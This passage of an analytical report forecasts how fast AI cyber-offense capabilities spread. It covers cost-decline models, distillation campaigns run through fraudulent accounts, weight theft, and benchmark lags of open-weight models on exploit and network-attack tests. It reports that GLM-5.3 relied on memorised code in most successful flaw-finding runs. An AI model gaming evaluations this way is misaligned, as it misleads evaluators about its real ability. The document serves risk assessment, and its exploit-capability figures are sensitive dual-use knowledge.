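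Tools that don't rely on a particular flaw can also become less effective, because defenders learn to recognise them, as they did with BEACON. Mandiant observed 321 malware families in its 2022 investigations, 157 of which it had started tracking that year. Some of those 157 may have been older tools that Mandiant hadn't noticed earlier, but attackers still seem to replace their software often. An AI agent that can rewrite its own tools would make this easier.

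Decay also affects when a state chooses to attack. If an AI model can replace an exposed exploit within days, a state has less reason to save its good exploits for important targets. The use delay could then shrink along with the access and adoption delays.

### Comparing the speeds

| Record | Change observed | Speed | Stage mostly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military cyber forces | 10 states in 2007, 61 in 2018 | 4 to 5 new states a year | Start of adoption |
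| EternalBlue | Leak to first worldwide attack | 28 days | Adoption and use |
| Spyware and forensics | At least 74 government buyers, 2011–2023 | About 6 a year, if none bought earlier | Access |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 release to peak share in Mandiant's cases | 9 years | Use |
| Zero-days | Others find and disclose a secret flaw | About 5.7% a year | Access |
| Patched flaws | Average time from patch to attack | 63 days in 2018, −7 in 2025 | Use |

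An open-weight release of a model that can run cyberattacks would be most like the EternalBlue leak, at least for groups that already have skilled hackers. They could plausibly begin using the model within weeks. For a state that has to build a whole organisation, the record of military cyber forces is a better guide and suggests it would take years. A model that people can use only through its developer's service is closer to spyware because the seller can refuse customers, though spyware sellers still supplied at least 74 governments.

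One leak is very little evidence, however, and forecasters mostly hear about the dramatic ones. Many leaked tools never cause a worldwide attack. The 28 days are therefore an example of how fast adoption can be, and the typical delay is probably longer.

Secret adopters are missing from every row of the table. Blessing can't count a unit that no government document or news report mentions. Researchers find spyware customers through leaked contracts and internet scans, which careful buyers can avoid. Mandiant can investigate an intrusion only after somebody notices it. These gaps make the counts too low, but the count of military forces could still be too high overall because it includes forces with little more than a name and a budget.

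Forecasters can sometimes estimate how many adopters they have missed by comparing two lists, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one security company has identified 20 groups using AI agents and another has identified 15, with 10 groups on both lists. The second company found half the groups on the first list, so it has probably found about half of all groups, which would put the total at about 30. Together the companies have identified 25, leaving about five that neither has found. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a group more likely to be on the other. In practice, careless groups tend to be on both lists and careful intelligence services on neither, so the true number is probably higher than 30.

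## Models of falling cost and wider access to AI

A forecaster can also estimate spread without counting earlier adopters. From a capability's cost, the rate at which that cost is falling and each actor's budget, the forecaster can calculate when each actor will be able to afford it. This method is useful for a technology that almost nobody has adopted yet. It predicts only when actors can get access to a model, and a gang that can afford one still has to make it work.

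### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) calculations, and the algorithm f_a turns those calculations into performance p:

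p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the largest spenders gain capabilities that nobody had before.

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost, which would be a fall of about threefold a year.

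Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual who reach the same dangerous capability one after another. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor has much better models and could use them to find software flaws before others exploit those flaws with weaker models. The large investor loses this advantage if performance has a ceiling, because it stops improving and the others catch up.

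### Three budgets

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train on 1 January 2027, and the cost falls threefold a year. A budget of B dollars is then enough after

t = ln($100 million / B) / ln 3

years. The table uses RAND's upper limits for a single operation as budgets: $10 million for a leading state-sponsored group, $1 million for a criminal syndicate and $10,000 for a lone professional hacker. It also gives the dates for a slower and a faster fall.

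| Budget | Cost halves each year | Cost falls threefold | Cost falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | April 2030 | February 2029 | January 2028 |
| $1 million | August 2033 | March 2031 | January 2029 |
| $10,000 | April 2040 | May 2035 | January 2031 |

The starting cost matters less than how fast it falls. If the capability cost $200 million instead, every date in the middle column would be less than eight months later. Changing the rate of decline from threefold to twofold would delay the lone hacker's date by almost five years.

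Because of the performance effect, a company that still spends $100 million in February 2029, when $10 million is enough for the original capability, can train a model that would have cost $1 billion in 2027. Leading companies have also been raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 and up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later, an increase of nearly threefold a year. If the company's budget grew at that pace, its advantage in computing power over the state-sponsored group would grow from tenfold to almost a hundredfold by early 2029, even though the group would by then have the capability that worried people in 2027.

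However, a threefold fall may overstate how fast costs drop for small budgets. The common estimate that better algorithms halve the required computing power about every eight months comes from a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for that gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that the others gave less than a further tenfold gain.

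A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with hardware gains of about 1.4-fold a year, it roughly halves the cost each year, as in the table's slowest column.

Much of the missing gain appears only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computing power than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. This trend was measured directly, but only in tiny models, so the size of the effect at the frontier is an extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large training runs, but adds that developers facing a long-term limit on computing power might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

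### Whether small budgets catch up

The access effect gives small developers yesterday's frontier. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a stronger claim, that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best models of the same date. Their argument starts from a scaling law, an equation that relates the computing power used in training, C, to a model's loss:

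L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and no model can get its loss below 1.7. Each further reduction takes more computing power than the last. The frontier developer therefore spends more and more for smaller improvements, while the small developer's loss still falls quickly as it adds computing power.

Both developers benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year (g_h) and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold (g_a). Only the frontier developer also increases its spending, by about 3.6-fold a year (g_i). If both start with computing power C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

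gap = A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^−α

where A is 1070 and α is 0.155. In the following table both start with $1,000, and the small developer never spends more on a model.

| Years | Frontier developer's spending | Small developer's loss above the floor | Frontier developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
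| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after

t* = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i)

years, which comes to 3.3 with these numbers. An older estimate of α, 0.057, moves the peak to about ten years. The eventual decline is therefore much more certain than its date. By year 20 the frontier developer would have to spend over $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so the assumed growth in spending has to stop at some point. That would help the small developer, because in the equation slower spending narrows the gap.

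Other assumptions are weaker. The equation assumes that both developers have every improvement in algorithms, but companies now keep many of their methods secret, and the improvements help large training runs most. It also assumes that both developers' models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. Many recent models also learn by trial and error or from AI-generated text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument holds for them.

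On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best models on the market and the best available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) peaked in 2023–2024 and then narrowed quickly. The narrowing fits convergence but came earlier than the training equation predicted, and a comparison based on model size was inconclusive.

### Why the measure matters for cyber ability

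MMLU-Pro has a top score of 100 per cent, so the scores have to converge if both groups keep improving towards it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up that shares authors with the earlier paper, worked out which measures behave this way. They call a measure P "meek" if

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1. Put simply, the gap disappears even though one developer's computing power grows much faster than the other's.

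Every measure with an upper limit is meek, but under some mild conditions an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Raising C a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ calculations, increases log log C by only 7 per cent. Most unbounded measures that people care about grow faster than log log C.

Fogelson and colleagues' main example is the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months at the frontier and that a fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55 per cent of the speed, starting from GPT-4's level. The table applies their formulas, which they offer as an illustration and not a forecast.

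| Years after the common start | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |

With the same models, the gap in success on one-hour tasks first widens and then shrinks, while the gap in time horizon keeps growing.

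Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some cyber harms depend on crossing a threshold, such as reliably reproducing a software flaw or automating a phishing campaign. Once a cheap model can do that, a better one adds little, so these abilities should spread. Better models may keep increasing the number of targets an attacker can handle, the speed of attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders, or the value of these abilities may depend on being better than the opponent.

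Attackers with small budgets will probably catch up first against neglected targets. If a clinic keeps running old, unpatched software, a cheap model that can break in once can probably do it again. A bank whose defenders use frontier models gets harder to attack as those models improve. A HACCA has to adapt when defenders respond, so a cheap one might work only against weak defenders. Success on an unchanging cyber range also has an upper limit, so small models could match frontier models there and still lose to them in a live contest.

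### Who reproduced GPT-3

The spread of GPT-3, which Ben Cottier traced in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), offers a historical check on these models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a better model seven months later. The first successful deliberate copy, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3, and Meta gave researchers access to its weights on request.

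| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are estimates, and Cottier gives a range of $5 million to $33 million for GPT-3's final run. The central figures imply that the cost fell sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year, close to the threefold rate in the worked example. But much of that fall came from one new generation of chips, up to six times as efficient as the old one, and an annual average does not show that costs can fall in jumps.

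A budget also has to cover more than one training run. The totals in the table are about four times the cost of the final run. If the $100 million in the worked example covered only the final run, the total would be $400 million and every date in the middle column would be 15 months later.

Skill can partly make up for a smaller budget. Cottier estimated that an actor with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed, because the larger budget would have covered the cost of their mistakes.

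He was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly built a comparable model on its own in those two years. Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. DeepMind and Google already had both, but they seem to have been held back by not realising how useful such a model would be. Publicity about GPT-3 made that clear. A similar failure to see the value of AI hacking systems will hardly slow their spread, because it is already obvious to states and criminals.

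Public institutions have since trained models at this scale. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) puts the training of Apertus-8B, a model from Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing centre, at 3.7 × 10²³ calculations, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Much larger models are free to download. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as GPT-3.

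GPT-3's level of performance became widely available, as the access effect predicts, but the largest spenders have also moved beyond that level, and the gap in spending remains. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Paying to train and paying to run

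An open-weight release removes the training cost for everyone else. In the worked example, all three actors would have access on the day of the release, including the hacker, who would otherwise have to wait until 2035. They would still have to pay to run the model.

Cottier estimated that even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would need computing power costing about 20 per cent as much as developing the model, with a range of 10 to 68 per cent. Someone with their own copy of a similar model could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240.

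Today's agents use far more computing power per task because they reason at length, call tools and retry after failures. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. Meanwhile, the price of running the best available models rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. The access and performance effects therefore apply to running costs too.

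This weakens a second argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that users with a fixed budget for running models will catch up even faster than developers with a fixed training budget. The paper assumes that such users can run a model effectively nine times larger each year until they can afford the best one. But if the best models also need more reasoning per task each year, the cost of keeping up rises.

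Prices already vary widely between models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks in mid-2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost an average of $89.90 a task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed somewhat worse but cost only $4.30. An attacker who can accept a slightly worse agent may save most of the money. A Mozilla executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) put the saving on routine office work even higher, at up to fiftyfold.

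Running a large model privately also takes a lot of hardware. Even if each of Kimi K3's parameters took only half a byte, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them would require eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A lone hacker would probably have to rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model.

Training costs and running costs limit attackers differently. A developer has to pay for training before the model can do anything, whereas an attacker pays running costs with each attack and can start small, then fund more attacks with the proceeds. Suppose an agent costs $5,000 to run against each target and succeeds one time in twenty. A gang with $20,000 can attack four targets and has a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $1,000, the same money pays for attacks on 20 targets and the chance rises to 64 per cent.

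The average cost of a successful attack also falls, from $100,000 to $20,000, so victims who would pay a $50,000 ransom become profitable to attack. Cheaper agents could therefore put smaller organisations at risk even if no new gang acquires the capability.

### Distillation and theft

Smooth cost curves leave out sudden savings, such as those from distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). If distillation makes training d times cheaper, it brings the dates in the worked example forward by ln d / ln 3 years. The Apertus team distilled their own 8-billion-parameter model into smaller ones, which performed competitively with other models of similar size while using up to ten times less computing power. A tenfold saving would bring the dates forward by 2.1 years at the threefold rate, but these were small models, and a developer trying to match frontier models might save much less.

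Some AI companies already distil other companies' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, all of which are useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

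The fees may be small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million (both invented figures), MiniMax's output would have cost about $390,000.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' AI development. They also said that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company obtained through distillation. Forecasters who took that figure as the price of a near-frontier model would overestimate the number of independent developers.

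The evidence that these companies copied outputs is strong, since Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers. How much the copying helped is less clear. The agencies say it significantly shortened development and reduced costs, but not by how much. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the chip controls that it says distillation undermines.

Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important in the later stages of training, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. An April 2026 White House memorandum said that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber abilities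 of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example.

Few criminal gangs could distil a frontier model themselves, but they can download one that someone else has distilled. According to the US agencies, Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help train Kimi K3, which anyone could then download. States may distil models for their own use. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found Chinese research that uses, or proposes using, distilled models for military and cyber operations.

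If developers block the fraudulent accounts or keep their best models private, distillation saves much less and followers have to rely on falling costs again.

Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it did not seem to have contributed to the spread of GPT-3-like models up to 2022. That pattern is weak evidence of how a model with valuable attack abilities would spread, especially now that companies publish less about how they train their models.

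In the worked example, stealing the model for $10 million is cheaper than training one until February 2029, when the cost of training falls to $10 million. The incentive to steal is therefore strongest soon after a capability arrives, when few others have it. If the state-sponsored group had a 10 per cent chance of stealing the model each year, it would have about a one-in-five chance of getting the capability before it could afford to train its own model. A forecast for such a group should include that chance of early access as well as the date from the cost curve.

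## Tests of how far open-weight models trail the frontier

For actors who wait for a model they can download, the access delay is roughly the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. This lag is easier to measure than most other aspects of the spread of AI.

### From scores to months

Researchers first score both groups on the same tasks. They then take the best open-weight model's score and look back for the date when a closed model first reached it. If F(t) is the frontier's score at time t and O(t) is the best open-weight score, the lag L is the number that satisfies

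F(t − L) = O(t)

If the frontier improves at a steady speed v, the gap between the two scores equals vL, so

L = gap / v

A lag therefore depends on how fast the leaders improve as well as on the followers' ability. A follower 10 points behind has a lag of ten months if the leaders gain one point a month, and two months if they gain five. When the leaders speed up, the lag in months can shrink even as the gap in points grows.

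The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Those figures imply that the frontier was gaining two points a month. But Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier since September 2024 rises by only 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

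The formula gives conflicting results partly because the frontier jumps with each new closed model, so a small error in a score can shift the matching date by months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The table shows its lag for several possible true scores within that interval.

| True score of Kimi K2.6 | Closed model that had reached it | Lag at release |
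|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| 151.6 (Epoch's estimate) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| 153.6 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 155.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.4 months |

Some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models' scores in the same way and cancels out in a comparison. But an error of 1.6 points could add more than three months to the estimated lag.

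Jumps at the frontier also affect the gap and the lag differently. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap to the best model on sale rose from 6.1 to 7.8 points, while the lag rose by three days. Dividing the average gap by the average lag therefore gives a poor estimate of how fast the frontier advances.

The lag also keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index and counted from the day each model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a new open-weight leader appeared every four months and was always 64 days behind at release, the average lag over the whole period would be about four months. Two researchers with the same data could therefore report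 a lag of two months or four, depending on whether they measured it at release or averaged it over time.

Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier, which is different from how far they lag behind it. The lag is the capability gap divided by the frontier's past speed, while the wait is the same gap divided by the open-weight models' future speed. In an invented example, if the leaders took two months to gain the 20 points that now separate them from open-weight models, and open-weight models gain four points a month, the lag is two months but the wait is five. The two are equal only if open-weight models cover the gap as fast as the leaders did.

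### The UK study of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test to compare the open-weight models GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen are suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI has 96 such tasks but used the 70 that allow comparison with older models. Running the full set with 50 million tokens per task didn't change which closed models the open ones matched.

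The second kind of test was the cyber range. In The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
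| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's headline figure is a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month upper end fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the cyber range than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier.

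The narrow tasks are stronger evidence than the range because there are many more of them. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, so its average doesn't hide a weakness on the hard tasks. On the range, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this kind of result whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

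The open-weight models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 | About $85 | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI compared the costs of two pairs of models on narrow tasks that both models in the pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On the range, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would help only if some of those runs got past the step where the model usually stalls. AISI rented the open-weight models from other providers, so real costs may differ.

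AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its software to get the most out of them. Refusals hardly affected the results, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a task, as it sometimes did, AISI asked again.

The narrowing since 2025 is plausible, but it rests on two models and may not last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February or earlier, which predate those jumps. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

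*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes results on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 along with the patch that fixes it, and earns up to 16 points per flaw, with more points for more powerful exploits. GLM-5.2, which was four months behind the frontier by date, scored 21.4 per cent, while the leader, Mythos Preview, scored 57.2 per cent.

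### Why the estimates differ

CAISI estimated lags from a scale on which models can be compared even if they took different tests. On this scale, a lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(d/400)

A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the weaker model solves it half the time, the stronger one should solve it 91 per cent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which was released four months earlier. This agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2's general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

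Epoch's estimates also vary by subject. Its collection *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months. On Epoch's cyber index, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
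| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models, on average | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Leading models | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2 months |
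| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, at release | 6 months |

The first row comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, which found an average gap of about 7 points. The last two rows differ because Raschka measured the best open-weight model overall and the best American one separately. Attackers can download either model, so the shorter lag is the relevant one.

An open-weight model can trail the frontier by much more in cyber than in general capability. Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind overall at release, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the strongest closed models in cyber. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41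 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

Results differ even within cyber, because finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, judged GLM-5.2 to be on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. But GLM-5.2 was far behind in CAISI's ExploitBench result, which concerns what a model can do once it has a flaw. Forecasts of when criminals can break into computers should rely mainly on tests of exploitation and of whole attacks.

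Public tests may also make trailing models look better than they are, since developers can train towards them and the answers can end up in training data. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were therefore 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and about 5 times on the private one. The gap didn't widen for Opus 4.8, whose odds were about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both tests. Epoch's furniture result is also consistent with longer lags on unfamiliar tests, although open-weight models may just be worse at interpreting images.

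The security company Irregular found direct evidence of memorised answers when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, though in some of these it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorising inflates scores on both sides. It shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models benefit from it more than frontier models do.

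The software around a model can matter more than any of this. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and at first got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 it had recorded for GLM-5.2. The 日本時事新聞 article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) attributes the low score to GLM-5.3 never submitting anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws.

The institute changed three settings for how its software handled the model's reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, while Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The institute couldn't say which change had raised the scores. A researcher who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was worse than its old one, and would have overestimated the lag by many months.

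### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful reference point because Anthropic considers it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level eventually, and the time an open-weight model took to do so is a real measurement of the access delay for a dangerous capability.

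It had not happened by July 2026. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model on the two governments' tests, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, far below Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed it among the models the company tested on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Anyone could therefore download GLM-5.3 from about the end of August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

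ExploitBench provides the most direct comparison.

| Model | Tester | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About 61% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 uses the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed one. CAISI's July score for GLM-5.2, 21.4 per cent, was almost the same as the Japanese single-attempt score of 21.0. This suggests that Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent, from the same CAISI tests, did not benefit from extra attempts either. If so, GLM-5.3 would be slightly behind Mythos Preview when both models have the same number of attempts.

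The average score is a poor guide to how many exploits a model finishes. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution with seven of the 41 flaws, while the leading models in the joint UK–US test managed 20. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different software and some of those leading models may have been stronger than Mythos Preview. It suggests that GLM-5.3 gets partway with many flaws but finishes fewer exploits than its average score would imply. GLM-5.3 still clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which achieved none. It was also cheap, at an estimated $679 for all 41 flaws, or about $17 each.

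ExploitBench has limits that apply to every model. It isolates V8 from the rest of the browser, including the protections that contain an attack after V8 fails. The V8 flaws it uses are also public, so a model may have seen exploits for them during training.

Epoch's controlled Firefox test, which Lee reported, is closer to real conditions because GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model built exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only a single click from the victim. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch counted releases and Anthropic counted patches, so the results can't show which model is better. They do show that a freely available model can now do a kind of work that made Mythos Preview notable.

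The case is weaker for attacks on whole networks. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios in which a model has to choose a route, move between machines and recover from failed steps. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

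Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is also inconclusive, because whether the index supports a match depends on the starting date. Counting back from the end of August gives late January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch published the figure, gives mid-March to mid-April, roughly when Mythos Preview was announced.

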